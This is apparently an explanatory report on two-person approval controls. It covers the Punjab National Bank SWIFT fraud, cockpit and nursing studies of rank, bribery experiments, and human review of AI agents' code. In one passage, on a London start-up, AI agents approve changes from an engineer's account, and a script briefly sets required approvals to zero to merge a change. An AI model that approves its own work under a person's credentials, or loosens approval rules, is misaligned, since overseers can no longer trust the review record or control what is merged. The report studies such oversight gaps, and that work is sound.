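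English judges turned down Modi's latest attempt to avoid extradition in March 2026, according to Three Raymond Buildings' *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused* (2026). No court had convicted him by then. His lawyers have argued that the letters were an ordinary credit arrangement and that PNB knew about it at the highest levels. Investigators accuse Gokulnath Shetty, the deputy manager, of issuing the letters. He spent almost six years in custody awaiting trial before the Bombay High Court granted him bail, as Verdictum's *He Is Aged 65 And Incarcerated Almost For 6 Years Awaiting Trial* reports. The account below therefore comes mainly from the bank and the investigators.

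*The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (2022), Westminster Magistrates' Court's extradition judgment, summarises the proper procedure from PNB managers' statements. The customer applied with documents for a real import. The branch head approved the letter if the customer had enough credit with the bank or had put down cash worth 110% of the amount. Staff in the foreign exchange department then sent a SWIFT message to the overseas bank, and at the same time entered the guarantee in PNB's ledger and charged a commission. For the fraudulent letters, investigators say, Shetty sent the SWIFT message without requiring the cash or credit limit and without entering the guarantee in the ledger.

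According to Firstpost, sending the message should have taken at least three people: a maker, a checker and an authoriser. But court documents and bank executives cited in Reuters' *PNB fraud* (2018) said Shetty had passwords that let him act as both the sender of a message and its reviewer. In at least some cases, a more junior official could do the same. A senior PNB executive conceded that sharing passwords wasn't best practice, but said it happened in busy branches, where staff did each other's work.

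If that is right, SWIFT recorded two approvals but only one person made a decision. The error correlation between those approvals is 1, because a person who wants a fraudulent message to go out will approve it under either name. The second log-in could not stop anyone who knew both passwords, and it made the record look as though a second person had checked the message. It might not have helped much if only the junior official had known the second password. His uncle told Reuters he was "just following orders of superiors", and two people with their own passwords can also collude.

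The letters could stay hidden for years because PNB had not connected SWIFT to its ledger, so staff had to copy each message across by hand. When Shetty didn't, the guarantee was missing from the bank's books. The extradition judge found that the only reasonable explanation for the missing entries was an intent to mislead PNB and prevent detection. Partners at two of PNB's outside audit firms told Reuters they could not have known, one of them because the transactions were "off-books". However many auditors examined the ledger, they all depended on Shetty, who had left the entries out, much as Swain and Guttmann's tax firm depends on a client who supplies false records.

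Comparing the ledger with SWIFT's own list of messages would have avoided that dependence. The first letter should have shown up the next day as a message with no matching entry, and so should the more than a thousand that followed. A former deputy governor of India's central bank says in The National's *How India’s biggest bank fraud was discovered* that banks were supposed to make this comparison by hand every day if they had not connected the two systems. Either nobody at the branch did it properly or somebody concealed the result.

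Separate evidence may be enough to catch an honest mistake, but a bank also needs a separate person to guard against fraud. Citibank's checker could reconcile his own payment because he wanted to know if it was wrong. A dishonest employee who reconciles his own messages will tick off the missing entries.

Shetty retired on 31 May 2017. In January 2018 the companies asked for new letters, and a manager at PNB insisted on full cash security. He then learned that eight older letters were about to fall due, and that the branch had no documents or ledger entries for them. Reuters reports that Shetty had worked at the branch since 2010, although banks normally rotate their staff. Rotation can expose such transactions even when nobody is suspicious, because a newcomer only has to ask an ordinary question about one that the last person never let anyone else handle.

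Even this might have failed, because one employee told investigators that the manager who supervised her after Shetty left said the companies had asked him to keep issuing letters without ledger entries or full cash security. The investigators have also accused the manager.

### What the regulator had asked for

On 10 August 2016, after a similar fraud at another state-owned bank, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), had advised banks to consider connecting SWIFT to their ledgers and to require a third level of authorisation for large transactions. The Mumbai court describes this advice in an order dismissing the charges against a former PNB executive director. It also cites an RBI official's evidence that, under a circular issued a week before that advice, banks should have been reconciling SWIFT messages with the ledger every day.

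So the RBI's guidance called for more people and also for separate evidence, which NIST's dual-authorization control does not require. At PNB, a third level of authorisation would have added another password, which staff could have shared as they did the first two, but a connection between the systems would have recorded every guarantee in the ledger, whoever had logged in.

In response to the guidance, PNB's senior managers met on 9 August to discuss connecting the systems. The technology department decided to wait for a planned software upgrade, and the chief executive approved the delay two weeks later. In October the RBI sent PNB an urgent questionnaire about reconciliation. PNB replied that no financial message could go out without a ledger entry and that its branches were reconciling the two. The Mumbai court called this reply false. The RBI had asked the right question, but it relied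 on PNB's description of its own controls, as Citibank's final approver had relied on an email.

The Indian government later told parliament that the bank was responsible for compliance, although the RBI also monitors it, as Firstpost's *Rs 12600 cr PNB scam* reports. This division of labour is reasonable for most rules but works badly for reconciliation, because a bank that isn't comparing the records may not know that anything is wrong.

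After the fraud came to light, PNB told its branches that three officers, instead of two, must create, verify and authorise each SWIFT message, according to The Quint. This conflicts with Firstpost's report that three were already required. PNB also stopped clerks from starting messages and had a central office authorise each message again. The central office is probably the more useful addition, since people who work in different buildings have fewer occasions to lend each other passwords. An Ernst & Young partner told Reuters that most private banks in India already sent their SWIFT messages through central offices and usually connected SWIFT to their own systems.

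### Why famous failures don't give a failure rate

The approvals failed in every case here, so these cases don't show how often two-person checks in banks work. Banks wire an estimated $5.4 trillion a day, according to Claims Journal, and newspapers don't report the payments that a checker stops.

Even a complete count of failures would not show how well checkers catch wrong payments. Citigroup reportedly had ten "near misses" of at least $1 billion in 2024 (Lang, 2025, *Bank error in your favor*). Quartz defines a near miss as one where a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. To judge the checkers, we would also need to know how many wrong payments of that size the makers entered. Suppose that makers at one bank enter 1,000 wrong payments in a year and the checkers stop 950, while makers at another enter 60 and the checkers stop 10. Both banks have 50 failures, but the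 first bank's checkers miss 5% of wrong payments and the second's miss 83%.

For the same reason, we can't calculate an error correlation from these cases. Even approvers whose errors were independent would sometimes approve the same bad payment, and a large bank would have some spectacular examples. The Revlon payment is good evidence of a shared cause because of the judge's finding about what the three people believed. Their three approvals alone would be much weaker evidence.

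The cases also make reconciliation look better than it is. The public almost never hears about errors that a second approver catches, and perhaps nobody finds out when reconciliation misses one. If Modi's companies had repaid the last 150 letters and asked for no more, PNB might never have looked for the other thousand. To learn which check catches more errors, a bank would have to count all the errors each one stops, including routine ones.

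## Can rank, loyalty or collusion turn two approvals into one?

Citibank's three approvers all believed that the Revlon payment was correct. But a second approver can approve an action that he knows is wrong. Suppose the retailer's second approver opens the database and finds the tax records. He approves the deletion anyway because the first approver is his manager, who has already agreed to it and will write his annual review next week.

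### Knowing about a problem and approving anyway

A second approver may approve a bad action because he doesn't see the problem, because he sees it and keeps quiet, or because he gains something if the action goes ahead. In the first case, a better screen or more time might correct his judgment. In the other two, his private judgment may be sound but doesn't affect his verdict, so clearer evidence would make him more certain of the problem without changing what he approves.

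An approver who keeps quiet isn't deferring to his colleague, because he still thinks she is wrong.

If the second approver keeps some of his objections to himself, the results can look the same as if the two approvers' errors were correlated. Suppose the two judge independently and each recognises 80% of bad actions, as before. Of the 20 bad actions the first approver lets through, the second recognises 16. If he objects to only half of these, 8 go ahead, along with the 4 he didn't recognise. He also keeps quiet about half of the good actions he wrongly suspects, so together they block 730 good actions instead of 965. Two approvers who always said what they thought, but whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, would produce the same 12 misses and 730 false blocks, so the company couldn't tell from its log that the second approver had recognised 8 of the 12 missed actions as bad.

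An approver with a strong enough interest in approving never objects, so all 20 bad actions go ahead however well he understands them. His interest may also affect what he believes. In *Bribery*, Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2016) had a referee pick the winner between two participants, each of whom could bribe her. When she could keep only the winner's bribe, the bribes distorted her judgment. An engineer who gets a bonus only if the storage project goes ahead is in a similar position and might not look hard for reasons to stop it.

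### Captains and first officers

Airline cockpits provide some of the best evidence on rank, because the captain and first officer are both qualified pilots who usually alternate between flying and monitoring, but the captain is in charge. The monitoring pilot's duties include challenging the flying pilot's errors before they become dangerous, so a first officer regularly has to correct the captain.

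The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the board had found the crew at least partly responsible. The researchers identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to notice or challenge someone else's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and in 53 of them the uncorrected error was one that the board considered a cause of the accident. First officers were responsible for 54 of the 70 failures.

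That last figure mostly reflects who was flying, rather than a reluctance among junior pilots to challenge senior ones. The captain was at the controls in 30 of the accidents, so the first officer was monitoring in 81% of them. Leaving out six failures by flight engineers, first officers made 84% of the failures to challenge, about what we would expect from their share of the monitoring.

It's more suggestive that captains were flying in 81% of the accidents when they fly only about half of all flights. Even after the NTSB excluded 22 accidents in which circumstances such as bad weather might have put the captain at the controls, the captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. We should see this pattern if first officers are worse at correcting captains than captains are at correcting first officers. But there are other explanations. For example, captains in a NASA simulator experiment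 took longer to decide whether to shut down a failing engine when they were also flying the plane. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the pattern.

Crews failed to challenge 28 of 51 bad tactical decisions, such as continuing a landing approach the pilot should have abandoned, but only 11 of 73 procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist. The NTSB suggests that a first officer can easily point out a forgotten switch, because nobody can argue about it, whereas questioning a decision may look like questioning the captain's authority. There may also be no obvious moment to object to something the captain hasn't done, and bad decisions may be harder to recognise. The retailer's second approver could probably tell his manager that a command names the wrong database, but would find it much harder to tell her that her plan for cutting storage costs is a mistake.

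Accidents are a biased sample, since an error that someone challenges in time is less likely to end in a crash. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, avoided this problem by studying ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 flights and recorded 899 deviations from procedure, most of them trivial. Crews corrected only 18% of the deviations. Captains who were monitoring corrected 27.9% of the first officer's deviations, while first officers who were monitoring corrected 12.1% of the captain's.

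This is a fairer comparison because it compares captains and first officers in the same role. But neither study could separate errors a pilot missed from errors the pilot noticed but didn't mention. Captains may notice more because they have more experience. In the accidents the NTSB studied, the median captain had 14,000 hours of flying and the median first officer about 5,100. Dismukes and Berman also found that first officers who were flying corrected the captain's monitoring at least as often as captains who were flying corrected the first officer's, although both did so less than 10% of the time. If rank alone kept first officers quiet, they should have corrected captains less often than captains corrected them.

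Silence probably explains some of the difference, though. In simulator experiments that Dismukes and Berman describe, captains tended to correct errors with commands and first officers with hints. First officers were also less likely to speak up if doing so would embarrass the captain. Pilots of either rank who hadn't challenged an error most often explained that they had noticed it but thought it too minor to mention.

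"Too minor" was usually true on the flights Berman watched, though it is also a convenient excuse. In the half of the flights that he and Dismukes examined for consequences, 89% of deviations had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. A first officer who mentioned every one would make the cockpit tense, and the captain might stop listening. Similarly, if an approver objects to every untidy command, people might not take him seriously when he finds the tax records.

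A single crash rarely shows which explanation applies. In 1994, a plane crashed in Charlotte, North Carolina, killing 37 people. According to GAO, which audits government programmes for the US Congress, the captain gave an incorrect order just before the crash and the first officer did not question it. The first officer may have thought the order was wrong and said nothing, or he may have agreed with it.

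### A doctor's order by telephone

In a well-known 1966 experiment on authority at work, Hofling and colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor phone hospital nurses and order an excessive dose of a drug. A Macmillan psychology textbook reports that 21 of the 22 nurses would have given it without hesitation. Nurses are a second check on such orders, and here that check almost always failed.

Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of students' revision cards. Rank and Jacobson thought the nurses could justify refusing because they knew what an overdose would do, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*.

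The gap between 21 of 22 and 2 of 18 is far too large to be chance, but we can't tell whether familiarity with the drug or the chance to consult a colleague made the difference. We also don't know how many of Hofling's nurses thought the order was wrong. Because the drug was unfamiliar, some may have deferred to the doctor, assuming there was a good reason for the dose, rather than kept quiet about an order they thought was wrong. Neither experiment compared a doctor's order with the same request from another nurse, so neither measures the effect of rank.

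According to JoVE, Hofling and colleagues also compared what nurses wrote they would do with what nurses actually did. The two can differ greatly, according to the revision cards. A company that asks its engineers whether they would refuse a manager's request should therefore not rely much on their answers.

### Who should go first?

If rank can silence a junior approver, a company might be able to avoid the problem by having that person review first. When the manager goes first and her junior colleague objects to only half of the mistakes he recognises, 12 of the 100 bad actions go ahead. If he goes first, he lets 20 through, but she has no reason to keep quiet about the 16 she recognises, so only 4 go ahead instead of 12.

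The evidence for having the more senior person approve second is indirect. The cockpit figures are consistent with it, and so is the finding that Scottish mammogram readers agreed more with a first reader who had more experience than they did. The senior sign-off that Amazon reportedly planned for AI-assisted code would follow this order.

But going first protects the junior approver only if he doesn't know what his manager wants. He may already know because she launched the agent or told the team that she wants the storage bill down by Friday. He may also approve a doubtful request because he expects her to catch any problem. And a senior person who goes second can still make the same mistake, as Citibank's final approver and the FBI's unit chief did.

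### Two officials and one bribe

People of equal rank can also withhold objections out of loyalty. If the two approvers are friends, the second may feel that refusing would let the first down, even if neither gains anything from the deletion. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied this conflict in an experiment where participants could follow a norm of collaboration or a norm of honesty. Money makes the conflict worse, and several researchers have tested whether a four-eyes rule still works when money is at stake.

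Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people play a bribery game for ten rounds with the same partners. The instructions never mentioned bribery. In each round, a client with 12 units of money could send some of it to an official, and the experimenter tripled the amount. The official could reject the transfer, accept it and grant the client a favour, or accept it and do nothing. The favour was worth 16 units to the client but cost the official 4 and outsiders 24. Keeping the bribe without granting the favour cost outsiders only 4. The outsiders were other participants or, in some sessions, the charity Doctors Without Borders, which received a smaller donation.

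In half of the sessions, two officials made these decisions together. Each first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could message each other for a minute. If they had not agreed by then, the favour did not happen, so either official could block it.

| | One official | Two officials, each paid in full | Two officials, sharing the bribe |
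|---|---|---|---|
| Client received the favour | 25% | 47% | 42% |
| Officials agreed from the start, and the favour went ahead | – | 24% | 22% |
| Officials disagreed at first | – | 32% | 39% |
| Share of these disagreements that ended in the favour | – | 73% | 53% |

Adding a second official nearly doubled the rate of corrupt deals. If two officials had each been willing to grant the favour 25% of the time, independently of each other, it would have gone ahead in about 6% of rounds. Most of the increase came after the officials learned that they disagreed. In those rounds, the official who had privately chosen to withhold the favour could have insisted on refusing, but usually gave way.

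Their messages suggest why. More than half of the 132 statements Schikora counted were about how to keep the bribes coming, and only about one in eight mentioned the harm to others. One official argued that they should cooperate because "otherwise we won't get any profit" in later rounds. When someone mentioned that harm, a message about future profits followed in more than three-quarters of cases.

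However, single officials did not reject bribes significantly more often than pairs did, so Schikora's experiment doesn't show that pairs are easier to corrupt. The difference arose after officials had accepted a bribe. Those working alone were more likely to keep the money and give nothing in return, which was better for the outsiders. Pairs rewarded large bribes more reliably, which encouraged clients to keep paying. The experiment therefore shows that two people can be better than one at maintaining a profitable corrupt relationship.

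The game also left out much of what makes a second official useful in real life. A corrupt bank employee has to worry that the colleague he approaches will report him, but Schikora's officials had nobody to report each other to and no jobs to lose. A favour cost the official 4 units, which represented the risk of punishment, but the amount was the same whether or not the partner was trustworthy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a four-eyes rule increases fraud, and much better evidence that a veto does little when both people profit from not using it.

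### Why the bribery experiments disagree

In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) instead put the second person on the briber's side of the game. Requiring two people to agree had no effect when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. A 2018 student paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, lists another experiment by Frank and colleagues in which a four-eyes rule increased corruption, as it had in Schikora's.

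Schikora's pairs played repeatedly and were more corrupt, while repetition made the four-eyes rule work for Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, so repetition alone doesn't explain why the results differ. The most likely explanation is that the two experiments gave the second person different jobs. A briber pays first and may get nothing back, so a cautious partner has a selfish reason to say no. An official already has the money when deciding whether to return the favour, and a partner who thinks ahead has a selfish reason to say yes. The experiments also measured different outcomes, bribes offered and completed deals.

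The retailer's approvers are more like the officials, because they decide whether to allow something that another person wants. They can collude without an outside briber. If the same two engineers approve each other's requests every week, each has a reason to be lenient, even if they never discuss it, because the other may respond to a refusal by refusing a later request.

Rotating the pairs makes this kind of exchange harder, and NIST suggests it to prevent collusion. But people who have just met may work less well together. In 7 of the 16 accidents for which the NTSB had the information, the captain and first officer were on their first flight together. At four airlines that the board used for comparison, about 3% to 11% of flights had newly paired crews. On flights Berman observed, new pairs made 22.4 deviations per flight and other pairs made 14.2, though the difference was only marginally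 significant. Approvers need much less teamwork than pilots do, so rotation probably harms their work less.

### When the first person adjusts to the second

The first person, like the second, can give a verdict that differs from what he thinks. Brown, Schaller, Westerfeld and Heusler studied bank loans and found that loan officers adapt their ratings of borrowers to the correction they expect from a second person.

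Suppose a loan officer thinks a borrower deserves 6 out of 10. She knows that the colleague who checks her ratings for mistakes usually takes a point off, so she writes 7. He changes it to 6, and the bank gets the right rating, but he can no longer tell from her rating what she thinks. If a new colleague takes over and trusts her ratings, the borrower keeps a rating that is a point too high.

An approver can do something similar with a yes or a no. The retailer's first approver might have doubts about a request but approve it anyway, because she expects her colleague to refuse if it's really bad. She has still looked at the request as carefully as ever, so this isn't loafing. If it raises the share of bad actions she approves from 20% to 40%, then 8 in every 100 get through both approvers instead of 4, even if he still catches 80% of those that reach him. In practice, more than 8 will probably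 get through, because he will take her approval as a sign that she had no doubts.

### How to protect a refusal

Rank does often reflect expertise. When a captain and a first officer disagree, the captain is probably right more often, and a company would make some terrible decisions if its junior staff overruled experts whenever they felt like it. But a junior approver can refuse a request without overruling his manager, because the refusal only has to delay the action until someone has looked at his reason. If his manager turns out to be right about the database, the company has paid for a few more days of storage.

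Discussion can bring out doubts as well as suppress them. On one of the flights Berman observed, the captain called for an engine to be shut down as they approached the gate. The first officer pointed out that the auxiliary power unit wasn't working, and the captain kept both engines running. On another, the captain skipped the briefing before departure and asked only whether there were any questions, and the first officer said he would like a briefing. In each case both pilots wanted a safe flight, so a few words were enough. Schikora's officials talked too, but they shared an interest in the wrong answer. Discussion can go badly even among honest people, as it did for the nurses who dropped a correct concern when a partner reassured them.

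A company can keep much of the benefit of discussion by having both approvers record a verdict before they talk. If the first private choices in Schikora's game had been final, the favour would have gone ahead in 24% and 22% of rounds instead of 47% and 42%, assuming the officials would have made the same choices. Those lower rates are no real improvement on a single official, so recording verdicts first is a weak defence when both people want the money. It should work better against deference and embarrassment. A record of both verdicts also lets an auditor question an approver who changed a refusal to an approval after talking to his manager.

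Ordering people to speak up is less reliable. Airlines require the monitoring pilot to call out when a landing approach is outside limits such as those on speed and engine thrust. Berman saw 11 such approaches, and monitoring pilots left out required calls. Eight of the crews landed even though they were still outside the limits at the point where the rules told them to abandon the approach.

Anonymity would protect a junior approver better, but it's difficult with only two people, because if the manager approved the deletion and it didn't happen, she knows who refused. The company could draw the second approver from a group of ten engineers and not tell the manager which one it chose. It would still need to record the name, because people check less carefully when nobody can find out what they did.

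## What does code review show about approving AI-written changes?

Software teams ask one engineer to approve another's work many times a day, and their tools record every decision. Since 2025, AI agents have written a growing share of that work. These records are probably the best evidence of what people do once approving an agent's proposals becomes routine.

### How a pull request gets approved

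Suppose the retailer asks its agent to change how the website calculates delivery charges. The agent edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. The pull request shows the diff, which lists every added and deleted line. Automated tests run on the new code, and other engineers can comment on it, request changes or approve it.

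On GitHub, where many companies keep their code, a team can block any change to the main version until the tests pass and an account other than the author's approves it. GitHub can also cancel an approval if someone edits the code afterwards.

When a person writes the code, requiring one approval already makes code review a two-person scheme. The author has checked the change, or should have, before asking a colleague to review it, so the author is effectively the first approver and the reviewer is the second.

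Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, observed and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing code, but only a small proportion of the comments concerned defects, mostly minor logic errors. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) also found that most of the problems fixed in review concern how easy the code will be to change later.

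Much of what reviewers normally do is tidy up code, so a reviewer can do that with an agent's code and still overlook a wrong delivery charge. This doesn't prove that reviewers miss many defects, since careful authors may leave few to find.

### Who is the first person when an agent wrote the code?

If an engineer at the retailer asks the agent for a change, reads the result carefully and passes it to a colleague for review, two people have checked it. If she passes it on unread, only her colleague has checked it. If the agent opens the pull request under its own name and she approves it, the record shows an author and a reviewer, but only she has checked it.

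Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests on public GitHub projects had been examined only by the developer who invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code therefore gets less independent review than people's code if that developer counts as its author, but more if she counts as an independent reviewer. For a four-eyes rule, it makes more sense to count her as the author, because she chose the task and will probably miss any misunderstanding in her own instructions when she checks the code.

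An approval sometimes leaves it unclear whether anyone looked at the change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of a London start-up that builds software for credit funds, where he was the technical lead and worked with two other engineers. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into its main version, excluding routine bot updates. Every change had passed its tests and had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an AI agent had submitted from Manji's account, and 57 of those changes were also marked as an agent's work.

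Manji made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agents, but he kept no record of which, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 approvals lacked a human decision. The other 192 changes had an approval from an engineer's account, but one of the two engineers said that agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to post them.

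As at Punjab National Bank, two accounts did not necessarily mean two people. The agents could also change the approval rule, because the account they used had permission to. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the requirement ten seconds later. This is one small company's report about itself, but the same thing could happen to any team whose agents share their engineers' log-ins.

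### Four hundred reviewers of agents' code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people review agents' work over time. It follows 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, mainly GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI Codex and Cursor. These reviewers left 11,429 reviews over about seven months, ending in July 2025.

Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late period. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. The researchers also sorted all the reviews into tenths, according to how many agent pull requests the reviewer had already handled:

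| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The rise in approvals looks bigger here because the table compares the two ends of the trend instead of its two halves.

Most reviews only left comments, and a pull request can collect several reviews before someone approves it, so an approval rate of 30% doesn't mean reviewers turned down the other 70%. The rate would rise if agents' changes needed fewer rounds of comments, even if reviewers eventually approved the same changes.

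Reviewers in the same projects approved human-written code less often over time. In January 2025, they approved 37.8% of the time when a person had written the code and 30.7% when an agent had. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agent-written code.

### Habituation or justified trust?

The rise has two main explanations. Reviewers may have become habituated, meaning they got used to agents' code being fine and stopped looking closely, or they may have learned correctly that the code deserved more trust. The difference matters a great deal for safety, but habituation and justified trust can produce the same approval rate.

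Suppose 20% of an agent's changes are bad, and a reviewer misses 20% of the bad ones and blocks 5% of the good ones. She approves 80% of all changes, and 5% of those are bad. If the agent improves until only 10% of its changes are bad, and she stays just as careful, her approval rate rises to 87.5% and 2.3% of the changes she approves are bad. Her approval rate would also rise to 87.5% if the agent stayed the same and she began to miss 57.5% of its bad changes, but then 13% of the changes she approved would be bad.

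Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more often while inspecting the code as closely as before.

This evidence doesn't separate the explanations well, because comments record the problems reviewers report, not how hard they looked. Reviewers have to explain what is wrong when they request changes, but they can approve without commenting if they find nothing wrong. Better code from the agents would have raised approvals and reduced comments even if reviewers had stayed equally careful.

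The study contains some evidence that better code doesn't explain the rise in approvals. The median size of a pull request barely changed, so reviewers weren't just getting smaller ones. In a statistical model fitted to each reviewer, approvals rose with the number of reviews the person had done and hardly at all with the date. An improving agent should have affected everyone at about the same time. But a person's experience and the date always increase together, and half of the reviewers had done no more than 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. When the researchers looked at each agent separately, only Copilot's rise was clearly more than chance, so it's possible that Copilot got better.

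Reviewers' experience could also improve the agents' code. Many people who review an agent's pull request also requested it, and with practice they might learn which tasks to give the agent and how to describe them. Their approvals would then rise with experience only for agents' code, as the study found. If teams gave agents the easier jobs and kept the harder ones, that could help explain why approvals of human-written code fell.

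The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think that requests probably spent longer in a queue and that reviewers spent less time reading them, but the records include only the total time. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, so we can't know whether reviewers were wrong to approve more of it. Habituation is plausible, since second checkers in Cymek and Manzey's experiment became less careful when their partners were nearly perfect, but this study is only weak evidence for it.

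### What newer data show

Coding agents have improved a lot since July 2025, so the study's approval rates are out of date even if its explanation is right. Agarwal and colleagues followed public projects for longer and found what looks like the opposite trend. Teams merged more than half of agents' pull requests without human review in mid-2025, but about 14% by early 2026, the same share as for human-written code.

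The two studies measure different things and overlap only briefly in time, though Agarwal and colleagues present them as disagreeing about whether oversight is getting stronger or weaker. More pull requests could get a review while each review becomes less thorough. A study of reviewers also leaves out people who merge agents' code without reading it. When those people start giving the code a quick glance, the share of reviewed changes goes up.

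Reviewers may also hold agents to a higher standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 pull requests by agents, almost all by Devin, with 953 by people in the same five projects. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's. Maintainers merged nearly all the approved requests from both groups. In one project, maintainers merged a deletion submitted by a human, but the same deletion stalled without approval when it came from a bot's account. Reviewers there apparently responded to who had sent the code as well as to the code itself.

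This could be prejudice against bots, though a human author can also answer questions and repair the damage if something breaks.

Teams merged 41% of the agents' requests and 80% of the people's. *Merged, Not Measured* attributes this gap to the approval step, but more than half of it comes from requests merged without another person's approval. Of every 100 requests from each group, about 33 by agents and 51 by people were merged with that approval, and 8 by agents and 29 by people were merged without it. Authors merged most of those 29 themselves, so about a quarter of human-written requests in these projects were merged on the author's judgment alone. A strict four-eyes rule would therefore have changed the handling of people's code more than that of agents'.

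### Rubber-stamping and correct quick approval

Rubber-stamping is better defined by the lack of any check that could have led to a refusal than by speed. A rubber-stamper would have approved the change even if it had been bad, so the approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no information about the change. People often accuse reviewers of rubber-stamping when they approve many changes quickly, but a reviewer can be quick because a change is easy to check.

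A quick approval can still follow a proper check. If the retailer's agent fixes a spelling mistake on a web page, a reviewer can read the one changed word and approve within ten seconds. She would have refused if the agent had also changed the payment code. Nobody could check a 900-line change that thoroughly in ten seconds.

Approving a change quickly can be legitimate. In under three weeks at Manji's company, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the code had changed after the review. In 29 of those cases, someone had only brought the branch up to date with the main version. One engineer described approving again as "close to zero effort" when the diff was unchanged. That is reasonable if a person or a tool has confirmed that the diff is unchanged and the tests have run again on the combined code.

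An approval can take a long time and still be a poor check, because the request may sit overnight before someone clicks the button, or the reviewer may read every line of the diff when the problem lies elsewhere. The retailer's approvers would have made the second mistake if they had spent an hour studying the command that deleted the tax database. Both engineers at Manji's company said that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One ran an agent's test five times and it failed three times, although the automated run had passed.

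To tell a rubber stamp from a real review, a team needs to know what the reviewer does with bad changes. Most changes are good, so an approved change will usually turn out well even if the reviewer didn't check it.

An approval can also hide the fact that the reviewer found a problem. The same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fixed a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. GitHub would have blocked them only if the engineer had refused approval until the figure was fixed.

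### Does another reviewer reduce defects?

There is little direct evidence on whether requiring a second reviewer reduces defects. Studies of project histories link participation in code review to software quality, as Agarwal and colleagues note. The best known is by McIntosh and colleagues. But a team that reviews its code thoroughly probably also tests it thoroughly, and these studies don't measure what one more compulsory approval would add. An experiment would have to randomly assign similar changes to one or two required reviewers and then count the defects that users later ran into.

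The evidence on whether reviewers influence each other is somewhat better. Code review tools usually show each reviewer's comments and votes to everyone else. Thongtanunam and Hassan studied tens of thousands of changes in two open-source projects. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) reports their finding that the share of reviewers who voted the same way as earlier reviewers was related to how prone a change was to defects, although other factors mattered more. This fits with reviewers copying earlier votes, but the cause may instead be that some changes are harder to judge than others.

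Spadini and colleagues expected an earlier reviewer's comment about one bug to draw a later reviewer's attention towards bugs of that type and away from others. To test this, they asked 85 developers to review code that contained several bugs, and showed only some of them such a comment. The comment made no detectable difference for three of the four bugs tested. The exception was a missing check for an empty value, which developers don't normally look for. Those who had seen a comment about one such bug were much more likely to find another, and they were no worse at finding the other type of bug.

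The experiment is reassuring about comments, but it did not test the effect of seeing an earlier approval. A comment that identifies a bug gives the next reviewer something to look for, like the checklist prompt that helped nurses catch drugs meant for another patient, whereas an approval suggests there is nothing left to find. A team could therefore reasonably show reviewers each other's comments about bugs while hiding their verdicts.

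### Amazon's reported senior sign-off

In March 2026, Amazon reportedly planned to require the second person signing off on AI-assisted code to be more senior. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements "false".

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that a document prepared for a meeting about the incidents named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail business.

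The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes what this friction involved, based on reports of other internal documents. It was a temporary measure covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. If it applied to every change to those systems, whether or not AI wrote it, then Amazon could have increased scrutiny of AI-assisted code without a separate rule for engineers who use AI. That explanation would reconcile most of the accounts, but it is a guess.

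*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* found that reviewers who were more familiar with the code were more likely to give useful feedback. Seniority is a poor substitute for that familiarity, because a senior engineer who signs off changes for several teams may not know any of their systems well. A senior reviewer is, however, less likely to keep quiet about a junior colleague's mistake.

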